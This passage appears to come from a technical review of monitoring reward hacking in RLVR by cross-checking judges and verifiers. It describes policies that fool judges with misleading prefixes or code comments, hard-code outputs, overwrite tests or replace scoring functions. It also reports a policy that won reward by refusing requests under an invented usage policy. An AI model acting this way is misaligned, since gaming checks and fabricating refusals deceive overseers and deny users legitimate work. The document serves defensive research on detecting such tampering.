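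Those are all generative judges. Huang and colleagues also tested two discriminative judges, which give only a verdict, and none of the main patterns fooled either of them more than 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that a response can change a generative judge's verdict by steering the text the judge writes, which can't happen with a discriminative judge. They also suggest that a discriminative judge may learn to ignore irrelevant wording because it is trained only to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Both discriminative judges came from the xVerify family, so some of the difference may be due to how its developers trained it.

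Greater accuracy on ordinary answers didn't guarantee robustness. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge for verification, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the success rate of misleading prefixes also rose, from 21.7% to 35.0%. A developer who chose the reference verifier by accuracy alone would have picked the fine-tuned version.

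### Judging code without running it

Suppose the policy hard-codes the year from the leap-year tests, `return year == 2024`, and adds a comment calling the function a complete implementation of the calendar rules. Python ignores comments, so the comment doesn't affect the unit tests, which the function passes. A judge, however, reads the comment along with the code. If the comment persuades the judge to accept the function too, the disagreement that should have exposed the cheat disappears. If instead the judge sets the reward and the tests are the reference verifier, the function will fail tests that cover other leap years, regardless of the comment.

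The wording of a model's responses can account for a large part of its score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Unit tests don't have this weakness, because their results depend only on what a program does.

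Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, built a benchmark for judges that assess code without running it. They collected solutions to competitive programming problems from models in four families and ran each solution to measure the share of tests it passed. A judge then saw between two and five solutions to one problem and had to pick the only one that passed every test. Random guessing would succeed 32% of the time. One version of the benchmark uses wrong solutions that pass 70% to 90% of the tests. Another uses solutions altered to exploit judges' known biases, making the wrong ones look better and the correct one look worse.

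Near-correct programs are important for cross-checking because they are the ones a thin test suite is most likely to accept. The faulty leap-year function `year % 4 == 0` gives the right answer for 397 of every 400 years, so a judge is useful only if it identifies the other three. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that training a judge to reason before answering made little difference at 1.5 billion parameters but was essential at 14 billion, especially with near-correct solutions.

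This result complicates the case for discriminative judges. A judge that answers immediately gives the policy less to manipulate, but it may overlook a bug that takes several steps of reasoning to find. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Huang and colleagues' judges compared a mathematical answer with a reference, while the judges in *Aletheia* compared several programs with one another. A judge in a cross-check usually sees one program at a time, so it can't use a better solution to spot what is missing.

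A judge may also be lenient towards its own output. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, list this *self-preference* among the known biases of judges. It is a particular concern in RLVR research because many judges and policies come from the same model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several of the judges discussed above are also Qwen models. A judge that favours models from its own family would be most lenient towards the rollouts it has to check. *Aletheia* avoids the problem by drawing all the solutions in a comparison from one model, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias. A developer could estimate it by giving the judge rollouts from several models, each rollout already known to be correct or wrong, and comparing the judge's error rates across models.

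### Judges with and without the reference answer

A judge that has the reference answer mainly needs to compare two answers. Without it, the judge must solve the problem or find the mistake in the policy's solution. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured the difference on 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response. They also built a harder set of 1,000 responses, on which the judges had the reference answer:

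| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy on hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90.0% | 74.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |

Yan and colleagues tested 12 models with and without the reference. Without it, the scores of 11 models fell by 5.6 to 19 percentage points. The exception was the smallest model, which scored below 50% either way.

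Despite its lower accuracy, a judge without the reference answer can detect a altered answer key that a judge with the reference would miss. Suppose someone changes the key for a problem from 42 to 24. A rule-based checker now rejects 42, and so does a judge that relies on the same key. A judge that solves the problem itself accepts 42, and its disagreement with the checker points to the altered key.

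Using a judge without reference answers to check the answer key works best on problems that the judge can solve easily. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. If the judge rejects an answer that matches the key on an easy problem, the key is worth checking. On a hard problem, the judge may have failed to solve it.

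Yan and colleagues built the hard set in *VerifyBench* by having five strong models, all with access to the reference answers, judge responses from a pool of about 1.45 million. They kept cases in which two judges disagreed with the other three, then had people label a sample. In the final set, 709 of the 1,000 responses were wrong. The researchers link this to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers.

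A verifier that rejected everything would therefore score 70.9% on this set. GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the five selecting judges, scored 72.6%, compared with 93.2% on the ordinary set. A judge with high average accuracy can therefore do little better than rejecting everything on the cases that divide other judges. These cases may be common among the disagreements a monitor reports, even if they are rare among all rollouts.

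On the hard set, Math-Verify scored higher than every judge on numbers (76.2%) and mathematical expressions (83.0%). The comparison somewhat favours it, because the set consists of cases that are hard for judges and contains mostly wrong answers, which a strict checker tends to reject. The result still suggests that a developer shouldn't automatically side with the judge when the answer is a number or a formula. Math-Verify scored only about 8% on multiple-choice answers and about 10% on free-text answers, so it isn't useful for checking a judge's verdicts on those.

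Judges also make some of the same mistakes as rule-based checkers. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a correct list because its values are in a different order, or a correct expression because it isn't simplified. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 78.1% on answers in the form of equations. If a judge and a checker reject the same unfamiliar notation, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

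The judge's verdict can also depend on how much of the response it reads. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested judges on about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The judges saw either the extracted final answer or the complete response, which averaged more than 4,500 tokens, and their verdicts depended heavily on which they saw. Some responses derive the right result but end with a wrong final answer. The benchmark counts these as wrong, as would a checker that reads only the final answer, but a judge that reads the whole response might credit the derivation. In a cross-check, the two verifiers would then disagree because they had graded different things.

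Li and colleagues also found that models trained specifically for verification were the most accurate, reaching 96.5% in chemistry, but tended to reject valid variants of an answer. General-purpose models accepted more of these variants but were also more likely to accept wrong answers. Replacing a general-purpose judge with a specialised one may therefore change which disagreements a monitor reports, even if the policy stays the same.

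### Error rates that change with the policy

A developer might measure a judge's error rates once, on a sample of labelled rollouts, and use them to estimate how much disagreement to expect. This assumes that the rates will stay the same for other policies and later stages of training. Ameur and colleagues show that they may change, because a judge's errors can depend on features of the rollout, such as its length, the type of task or the number of tool calls, and different policies produce different rollouts.

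Ameur and colleagues cite, but didn't rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent rollouts with expert labels. Three judges accepted between 84% and 88% of the successful rollouts in the shortest third, but only 18%, 36% and 48% in the group that contained the longest rollouts and those that hit a limit. Ameur and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove length alone caused the drop. Longer rollouts may also come from harder tasks.

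The effect on a cross-check could be large. Suppose a policy succeeds on 500 of 1,000 tasks, and an error-free database check sets the reward. A judge that recognises 88% of successful rollouts will reject 60 of those 500. If training then makes the rollouts longer, and the judge recognises only 36% of successes, it will reject 320 of the 500. The number of rollouts that the database check accepts and the judge rejects has risen more than fivefold, although the policy is still doing the tasks without tampering.

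Correcting for the judge's known error rates doesn't solve the problem if those rates are out of date. The standard correction estimates a policy's true success rate as

(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

where p is the share of rollouts that the judge accepts, s is the share of successful rollouts that it accepted in the labelled sample, and t is the share of failed rollouts that it rejected there. The denominator is the judge's J. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains when the judge's rates for the new policy are s* and t* instead:

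error = [θ(s* − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t*)] / (s + t − 1)

Here θ is the policy's true success rate. In the example above, θ is 0.5, s is 0.88 and s* is 0.36. If the judge also rejects 90% of failed rollouts in both cases, it accepts 23% of all new rollouts, and the correction turns this into an estimated success rate of 17%, compared with a true rate of 50%. The error is zero if the judge's rates haven't changed or if the changes cancel out.

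Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge can increase errors, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, including when it is wrong. If the judge correctly classifies a successful long rollout 36% of the time, and its verdicts on that rollout are independent, a majority of three will be correct only 30% of the time.

Stronger policies can also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even if the judge accepted every correct response, its J on the strong model's output would be only 0.17. The study compared different models rather than stages of one training run. For judges that have the reference answer, Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline during training as a hypothesis that researchers haven't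 yet tested directly.

Some evidence comes from training with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical study and report the share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't met. Under a weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% over training, but it showed no such trend under a strong judge.

A judge's weakness can also stay hidden until a policy is able to exploit it. One judge in Huang and colleagues' study caused no visible reward hacking during training, yet empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time in direct tests. They suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. A training run without visible reward hacking therefore doesn't prove that a judge is robust, since a stronger policy might still exploit it.

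Measuring a judge separately on each kind of rollout takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated rollouts into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement covered an average of 21% of the new policy's rollouts. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but estimates of the success rate were still off by about 8 percentage points on average. When the researchers instead corrected the estimate using human labels for a random 12% of the new policy's own rollouts, the average error was about 2 points.

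## What can agreement or disagreement prove when no verifier is trusted?

The error rates in the last two sections came from rollouts labelled by people, stronger models or more thorough tests. A developer watching a training run usually has only the verifiers' verdicts. In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proved that a developer can't tell from one verifier's verdicts whether some of the rollouts it accepted are wrong, no matter how many verdicts they collect. A second verifier adds some information, but to estimate an error rate from two sets of verdicts, the developer has to make assumptions about how the verifiers err, and tampering tends to break those assumptions.

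### The record of a single verifier

Moya and colleagues give the monitor access to every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. It lacks only information about correctness from outside the verifier. They also assume that the verifier stays the same throughout training and accepts every correct response, so its only possible errors are false positives.

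The proof compares two training runs that use the same prompts, verifier, starting policy, training algorithm and random choices. Every response that the verifier accepts is correct in the clean run, but some accepted responses are wrong in the flawed run.

1. Both runs start from the same policy, so their records are identical before training.
2. Suppose the records are still identical after some number of steps. The training algorithm uses only the record and the random choices, so both runs pick the same prompt and the policy writes the same response.
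3. The verifier is the same program in both runs, so it returns the same verdict.
4. The same verdict leads to the same update, and the records are still identical after this step. By induction, they stay identical for the whole of training.
5. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore reach the same conclusion about both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the clean run. If it raises none, it misses the errors in the flawed run.

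A monitor that makes random choices does no better, because its detection rate in the flawed run equals its false alarm rate in the clean one.

Knowing in advance that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. Moya and colleagues take a run with both correct and wrong accepted responses and swap the two labels. The record doesn't change, so a guess about any particular response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The same swap rules out an automatic correction that is guaranteed to make wrong accepted responses rarer without also making correct ones rarer, because an update that does this under one labelling makes only correct ones rarer under the other.

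They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits and was wrong before that. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct.

The theorem shows that no monitor is guaranteed to work without knowing how the content of a response relates to its correctness. It doesn't imply that every monitor fails on every task. The rules of the digit task supply this knowledge, so anyone who reads them can see that the policy's answers are wrong. Dropping the assumption that the verifier accepts all correct work doesn't make a guarantee possible, because it only adds more labellings that fit the same record.

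### What a second verdict adds

In Moya and colleagues' analysis, the missing information comes from audits. An audit reveals whether one accepted response is really correct, and so eliminates every labelling that says otherwise. (They also use audits to correct the policy's updates.)

A reference verifier is weaker than an audit because its verdict can be wrong too. If the reference is also a fixed program, the proof above still holds with two verdicts per rollout instead of one, and the combined record is still consistent with many different labellings.

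If two verifiers check the same thing and disagree about a rollout, one of them must be wrong, because the rollout is either correct or incorrect. This requires no further assumptions. If they disagree on 18% of rollouts, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, so at least one verifier is wrong on 9% or more, though we can't tell which one from the verdicts alone.

Agreement does not put an upper limit on how often verifiers are wrong. Two verifiers that never disagree may both always be right, or they may be wrong on the same items. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of how reliable language-model judges are on individual items, points out this limitation in vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement. Vote entropy is highest when a panel splits evenly and zero when the panel is unanimous, whether its verdict is right or wrong.

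Stronger conclusions depend on what the developer assumes. If the reference verifier never rejects correct work, then every rollout that it rejects and the training verifier accepts is the training verifier's false positive. That assumption would be justified for few of the verifiers in the previous two sections.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no way to find out for certain who is ill. Under some conditions they can still work out the error rates of both tests, and counting the unknowns shows when this is possible.

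Two verifiers can produce four combinations of verdicts: both accept, both reject, only the first accepts, or only the second accepts. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to the total number of rollouts, so only three of them are free to vary. Three frequencies aren't enough to determine the five unknowns, which are the share of rollouts that are correct and each verifier's false positive and false negative rates.

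Suppose that out of 1,000 rollouts, both verifiers accept 410 and both reject 410. The training verifier alone accepts 90, and the reference verifier alone accepts the other 90. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly, if the verifiers' errors are unrelated. In each one, a verifier's false positive and false negative rates are equal:

| Explanation | Correct rollouts | Error rate of training verifier | Error rate of reference verifier |
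|---|---|---|---|
| The verifiers are equally reliable | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| The training verifier is perfect | 500 | 0% | 18% |
| The reference verifier is perfect | 500 | 18% | 0% |

A developer who looked only at these counts couldn't tell a faultless training verifier from one that accepts 18% of wrong rollouts.

A third verifier can make it possible to estimate every verifier's error rates without trusting any of them. Three verifiers produce eight combinations of pass/fail verdicts, and because the frequencies sum to one, seven of them are free. There are also seven unknowns: the share of correct rollouts and two error rates for each verifier. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) works through this count for diagnostic tests. The tests must be *conditionally independent*, which means that among ill people, and separately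 among well people, one test's mistakes don't make the other tests' mistakes any more likely.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. In RLVR, the populations could be an easy and a hard set of tasks. Each set supplies three frequencies, for a total of six. If the error rates are the same on both sets, there are also six unknowns: two success rates and four error rates.

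In the example, the second set helps rule out some explanations. Suppose that on 1,000 rollouts from harder tasks, each verifier accepts 260 and they both accept 170. If the training verifier were perfect, 260 of these rollouts would be correct and 740 wrong. A reference verifier with an 18% error rate would then accept about 213 of the correct rollouts and 133 of the wrong ones, or 346 in total. The reference verifier accepted only 260, so this explanation fails. By symmetry, the reference verifier can't be the perfect one either. Two equally reliable verifiers with 10% error rates fit the counts if 200 of the rollouts are correct. Each would accept 180 correct and 80 wrong rollouts, and they would both accept 162 correct and 8 wrong ones.

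Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from an American school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of people in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium were infected, and that the first test missed 3.4% of infections and the second 3.1%. Researchers in the sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. Among those patients, the first test missed 3.0% and the second 3.3%, close to the estimates. This comparison can't check the false positive rates, though, because all 362 patients were ill.

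For three or more verifiers, researchers often use a method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, which needs no labels. It uses a guess at each verifier's error rates to calculate how likely each rollout is to be correct, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Even when there are at least as many equations as unknowns, these methods cannot distinguish a set of estimates from its mirror image, in which correct and wrong rollouts are exchanged. In the example, two verifiers that each accept 10% of correct rollouts and 90% of wrong ones would produce the same counts. Hui and Walter exclude the mirror image by assuming that the established test is better than chance, meaning that its J is positive. This assumption is safe for an honest verifier, but it can fail for a training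 verifier that a policy has learned to exploit, because wrong rollouts may then earn more reward than correct ones.

A developer can also reduce the number of unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson mention fixing a value that is already known, for example by treating one test as free of false positives. If the developer has measured both error rates of one verifier on labelled rollouts and trusts that they still apply, adding a second verifier leaves three unknowns to estimate from three frequencies. But the developer is then trusting the first verifier, at least on average.

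### How tampering breaks the assumptions

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies Hui and Walter's method to livestock, lists the method's three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. Tampering threatens the last two assumptions. The developer can meet the first by choosing sets of tasks that differ in difficulty, though Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can do very badly if the populations are too similar.

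A policy that games its verifier raises the verifier's false positive rate during training, especially on tasks with an exploitable flaw. A poisoned environment may likewise affect only one of the two task sets.

Suppose the policy has found an exploit that raises the training verifier's false positive rate on the harder tasks from 10% to 30%. The training verifier now accepts 420 rollouts instead of 260, and the two verifiers both accept 186 of them. With these counts, Hui and Walter's equations imply that the reference verifier accepts 170% of correct rollouts, which is impossible, so the developer can tell that an assumption has failed. If a weaker exploit raises the false positive rate on the harder tasks to only 15%, the equations give wrong numbers that look believable. They put the training verifier's false positive rate at about 17% on both task sets, and the share of correct rollouts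 that the reference verifier accepts at 98% instead of the true 90%.

Comparing an early checkpoint of the policy with a later one, instead of comparing two task sets, has the same problem. The success rates differ, as the method requires, but the training that changed them may also have changed the verifiers' error rates.

Shared errors are harder to notice. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* reports that ignoring them biases the estimates, and that the analyst needs to know which tests err together, ideally from understanding how the tests work. A model can include a term for the dependence between two tests, but Lewis and Torgerson explain that each term adds an unknown, and three verifiers on one task set provide no spare frequencies for estimating it.

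Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how large the bias can be. They asked seven open-weight models to judge responses from the two sets of questions in Yan and colleagues' *VerifyBench*, using three prompts and collecting ten verdicts per response from each model and prompt. For each of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, they estimated the judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts alone, then compared the estimates with human labels.

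The standard method, which treats the ten verdicts as independent, underestimated the sum of the false positive and false negative rates in all 42 cases, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% interval for the false positive rate never contained the rate calculated from the human labels. A judge tends to repeat its verdict on the same response, so most responses receive ten acceptances or ten rejections. Independent verdicts would be this consistent only if the judge were very accurate, so the method underestimates the judge's error rates.

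Zhang and Martinez then added one parameter for the correlation between verdicts. They proved that when this parameter is unknown, four verdicts per item are necessary but not always enough, and five are enough in almost every case. If a judge's verdicts on an item are always identical, no number of verdicts is enough. On the easier question set, the new intervals for the false positive rate contained the labelled value about 90% of the time, but they were about twelve times wider than before, averaging 53 percentage points.

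They also tested how much a few labels help. In the 35 cases where the judge's J was positive, revealing the true label for 10% of the responses reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 12 percentage points to about 3. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose which responses to label so that the share of correct ones matched the whole sample. The labels did not make it any easier to tell which of the remaining responses were wrong. A developer may therefore learn from a small audit that a training verifier accepts too many rollouts, but not which ones it wrongly accepted.

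### How many independent votes a panel contains

Adding more judges can give more frequencies than unknowns, and this works if the judges' errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 main items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer.

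The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula from survey sampling that Xin used for groups of rollouts converts this into a number of independent votes. For n judges with an average correlation of 0.391, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.391)

With nine judges, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18, so nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so more judges with the same correlation would add little.

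This makes agreement much less reassuring. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, the best single judge on 71.8%, and Dawid and Skene's method on 70.7%.

Some of the correlation could come from the items, since a difficult or ambiguous item may mislead every judge separately. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes any other connection between the judges. The average correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty accounts for only a small part of the original correlation. Even on the items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, at 1.94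 votes.

Two other studies applied the same formula to different tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product descriptions in an online shop.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Independent votes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
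| Nine judges from seven families | 0.391 | 2.18 | Kohli |
| Ten judges (five open-weight models, two prompts each) | 0.206 | 3.51 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three frontier judges from three companies | 0.56 | 1.41 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six frontier judges | 0.44 | 1.88 | Hossain and colleagues |
| The six frontier judges and five open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.83 | Hossain and colleagues |
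| 21 judges (seven families, three prompts each) | 0.36 | 2.6 | Scarinci and colleagues |

Choosing judges from different model families helped only a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth. Scarinci and colleagues found a modest benefit. Three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for three prompts within one family.

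Mixing strong and weak judges made a bigger difference. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time but tended to fail on the same items. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07, so adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of independent votes. However, the larger panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). The number of independent votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel of bad judges can score well on it.

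Unanimity isn't always weak evidence. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, an expert reviewed 100 cases in which all 21 judges agreed with one another and with the original label, and overturned none. Checking whether a product title mentions a colour leaves less room for shared mistakes than judging ambiguous sentences. Neither study included anyone trying to mislead the judges.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, originally labelled 52 real papers as fake. A check against bibliographic databases corrected these labels. Three models from different companies then judged the 52 papers along with 80 invented citations. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of the invented citations but on only 32.7% of the real papers, with "uncertain" counted as a verdict of "invented". The models' majority vote would therefore have confirmed most of the errors that the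 databases corrected.

These panels consist only of language models, so the results don't measure how strongly a judge's errors correlate with those of a test suite or a rule-based checker, which is the correlation that matters most for cross-checking. Hossain and colleagues also show that if a fault affects only a few judges in a panel, the average correlation may fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. A low correlation measured on honest rollouts therefore doesn't guarantee that the verifiers will stay independent once a policy finds something that fools several of them.

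### What each verifier reads

Because tampering can create correlations that weren't there before, a developer also needs to consider which verifiers a single change could affect. The inputs of each verifier give a first answer:

| Verifier | Problem | Reference answer | Tests | Response text | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | no | yes | no | final answer only | no |
| Unit tests | no | no | yes | code only | those the run loads |
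| Check of the final state | no | expected state | no | usually no | records or database |
| Judge with the reference answer | yes | yes | if supplied | yes | if supplied |
| Judge without the reference answer | yes | no | if supplied | yes | if supplied |
| Program that recomputes the answer | yes | no | no | final answer only | no |

If two verifiers read the same input, someone who falsifies it can mislead both. For example, if someone falsifies the answer key, a rule-based checker and a judge that both use the key will accept the falsified answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

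Adding a judge that doesn't read the key helps only if the developer looks at the cases where it disagrees with the other verifiers. Suppose someone has falsified the keys for some tasks and the policy has learned to give the falsified answers. Of 1,000 rollouts, 500 are correct, and all three verifiers accept them. Another 300 give a falsified answer. The checker and the judge that reads the key accept these, but the judge that doesn't read the key rejects them. The remaining 200 are wrong in ordinary ways, and all three reject them.

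A majority vote would count 800 of these rollouts as correct, and the seven-unknown calculation gives the same result while fitting the counts exactly. It estimates that the two verifiers that read the key make no mistakes and that the judge without the key rejects 37.5% of correct rollouts. In fact, that judge was the only verifier that was right about every rollout. Adding a fourth verifier that also read the key would make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

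At least one verifier must therefore work without the answer key, which can make it less accurate. Zhang and Martinez withheld the reference answer in one of their three prompts. With that prompt, all seven judges had a J of zero or below on the harder set of questions, meaning they accepted wrong responses at least as often as correct ones. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters and mostly ran with extended reasoning switched off, and Yan and colleagues had built the set from cases on which judges disagree. Stronger judges should therefore do better on ordinary tasks. For tasks like Countdown, a program that recomputes the answer avoids the problem.

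The same reasoning applies to the other columns. If a judge treats the supplied unit tests as the definition of correct behaviour, it may also overlook a case the tests omit. If someone has altered the problem statement, a judge without the key will solve the altered problem. Verifiers that share no inputs can still miss an attack. Poisoned data can leave every correctness check right, as in *Backdoors in RLVR*, and so produce no disagreement.

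### A policy that also fooled other judges

Every verifier must read some part of the policy's output, so the policy can cause different verifiers to make the same errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit one judge and also fooled others.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on open-ended requests, such as writing an essay, with a small judge scoring each response from 0 to 9. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the policies at intervals but never set their reward. The small judges had, though, learned to score from examples it supplied. Some of them gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning.

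Cross-checking with gpt-oss-120b worked when the training judges didn't reason. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A developer comparing the two would have seen the scores diverge.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently used the same trick. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers revised the larger judge's instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still didn't detect it.

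The two judges had much in common because one had learned its reasoning from the other. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the gap between the two scores reappeared. This suggests that a model is a poor reference verifier for a training judge that learned to reason by imitating it.

Shared training doesn't explain everything, though. The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a third model, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's responses about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the policy or its judge, and the benchmark used different requests and a different scoring method. The trick worked less well on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the same policy won only 39% of comparisons,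 and policies based on two Qwen models didn't do as well as the Llama policy.

These requests had no answer key or tests, so Liu and colleagues could only compare judges with each other. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy that fools a judge in mathematics or programming would also get past a rule-based checker or a test suite.

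## How are paired verdicts turned into a tampering alarm?

A monitor can't prove tampering from verdicts alone, but it can pick out the rollouts that most deserve a closer look. It counts how often one verifier accepts what another rejects, and raises an alarm when this happens more often than it did in clean conditions. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the whole rollout, including any files and records it changed, and normalise its final answer once.
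2. Run each verifier separately on its own copy of the saved rollout.
3. Record each result as an acceptance, a rejection, a parse failure, or a timeout or crash.
4. Sort the rollouts by their pattern of results, such as "tests accept, judge rejects".
5. Compare the rate of each pattern with its rate in a clean baseline.
6. Review rollouts from patterns that are rare in the baseline but have become more common.

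### Making the verdicts comparable

Normalising an answer means removing differences that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces or a final full stop. Xin found that stray whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures in one common checker setting, so running a single normalising program before any checker can prevent many false alarms. But every checker then depends on that program. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes checkers that accept the first number they find, or miss that a response gives two contradictory final answers. A normaliser that keeps only one of those answers would hide the contradiction from every checker, so the judge should receive the original response as well.

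Each verifier needs its own copy of the material it checks, because running one verifier can change the input to the next. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists ways trained policies have interfered with their own grading, including overwriting unit tests and replacing the scoring function while the program runs. If two verifiers share a process, the replacement may corrupt both. Xin ran every check in its own subprocess with a five-second limit, and pinned the version of a parsing library whose behaviour differs between releases. A subprocess isn't enough protection against hostile code, though. Ray warns that his own test harness, which also uses subprocesses, isn't safe for untrusted programs. The judge should not be given the test results, because it may repeat them.

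Ray also shows why parse failures need their own category. He gave a validator called jsonschema 80 faulty tool calls. It couldn't parse any of them, so it accepted none and got a seemingly perfect score without checking their content. Ray and Xin both report *coverage*, the share of inputs on which a verifier reached a verdict, alongside its acceptance rate. If a checker's coverage drops during training, the policy may have started writing responses that the checker can't parse.

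A judge may also give different verdicts on the same rollout. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic environments, had language-model judges assess each of 100 rollouts five times. Two verdicts by GPT-5.1 on the same rollout matched 95.5% of the time. Some disagreements between a judge and another verifier will therefore disappear if the judge runs again.

### What each pattern can mean

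Almost every pattern has both honest and dishonest explanations:

| Pattern | Likely honest causes | Likely tampering causes |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts, judge rejects | The judge can't solve the problem or misreads the notation; the checker tolerates too large an error | The policy has learned a falsified answer key or exploits the way the checker extracts answers |
| Checker rejects, judge accepts | The checker can't match an equivalent answer; the judge credits a good derivation with a wrong final answer | The response manipulates the judge; someone has changed the key so that correct answers fail |
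| Checker can't parse, judge accepts | The policy gives a correct answer in the wrong format | The policy sends an empty response or a stock phrase that fools the judge |
| Tests accept, judge rejects | The tests miss a case; the judge misreads correct code | The policy hard-codes the expected outputs, deletes assertions, replaces the scoring function or ends the program early; someone has removed a test |
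| Tests or state check reject, judge accepts | The tests require an unstated detail; the environment is faulty | Comments or confusing output mislead the judge; someone has altered the tests |
| All accept | The work is correct; the verifiers share a gap | The policy fools every verifier; someone has falsified an input that they all read |
| All reject | The work is wrong; the verifiers share a blind spot | Someone has changed a shared answer key so that correct answers fail |

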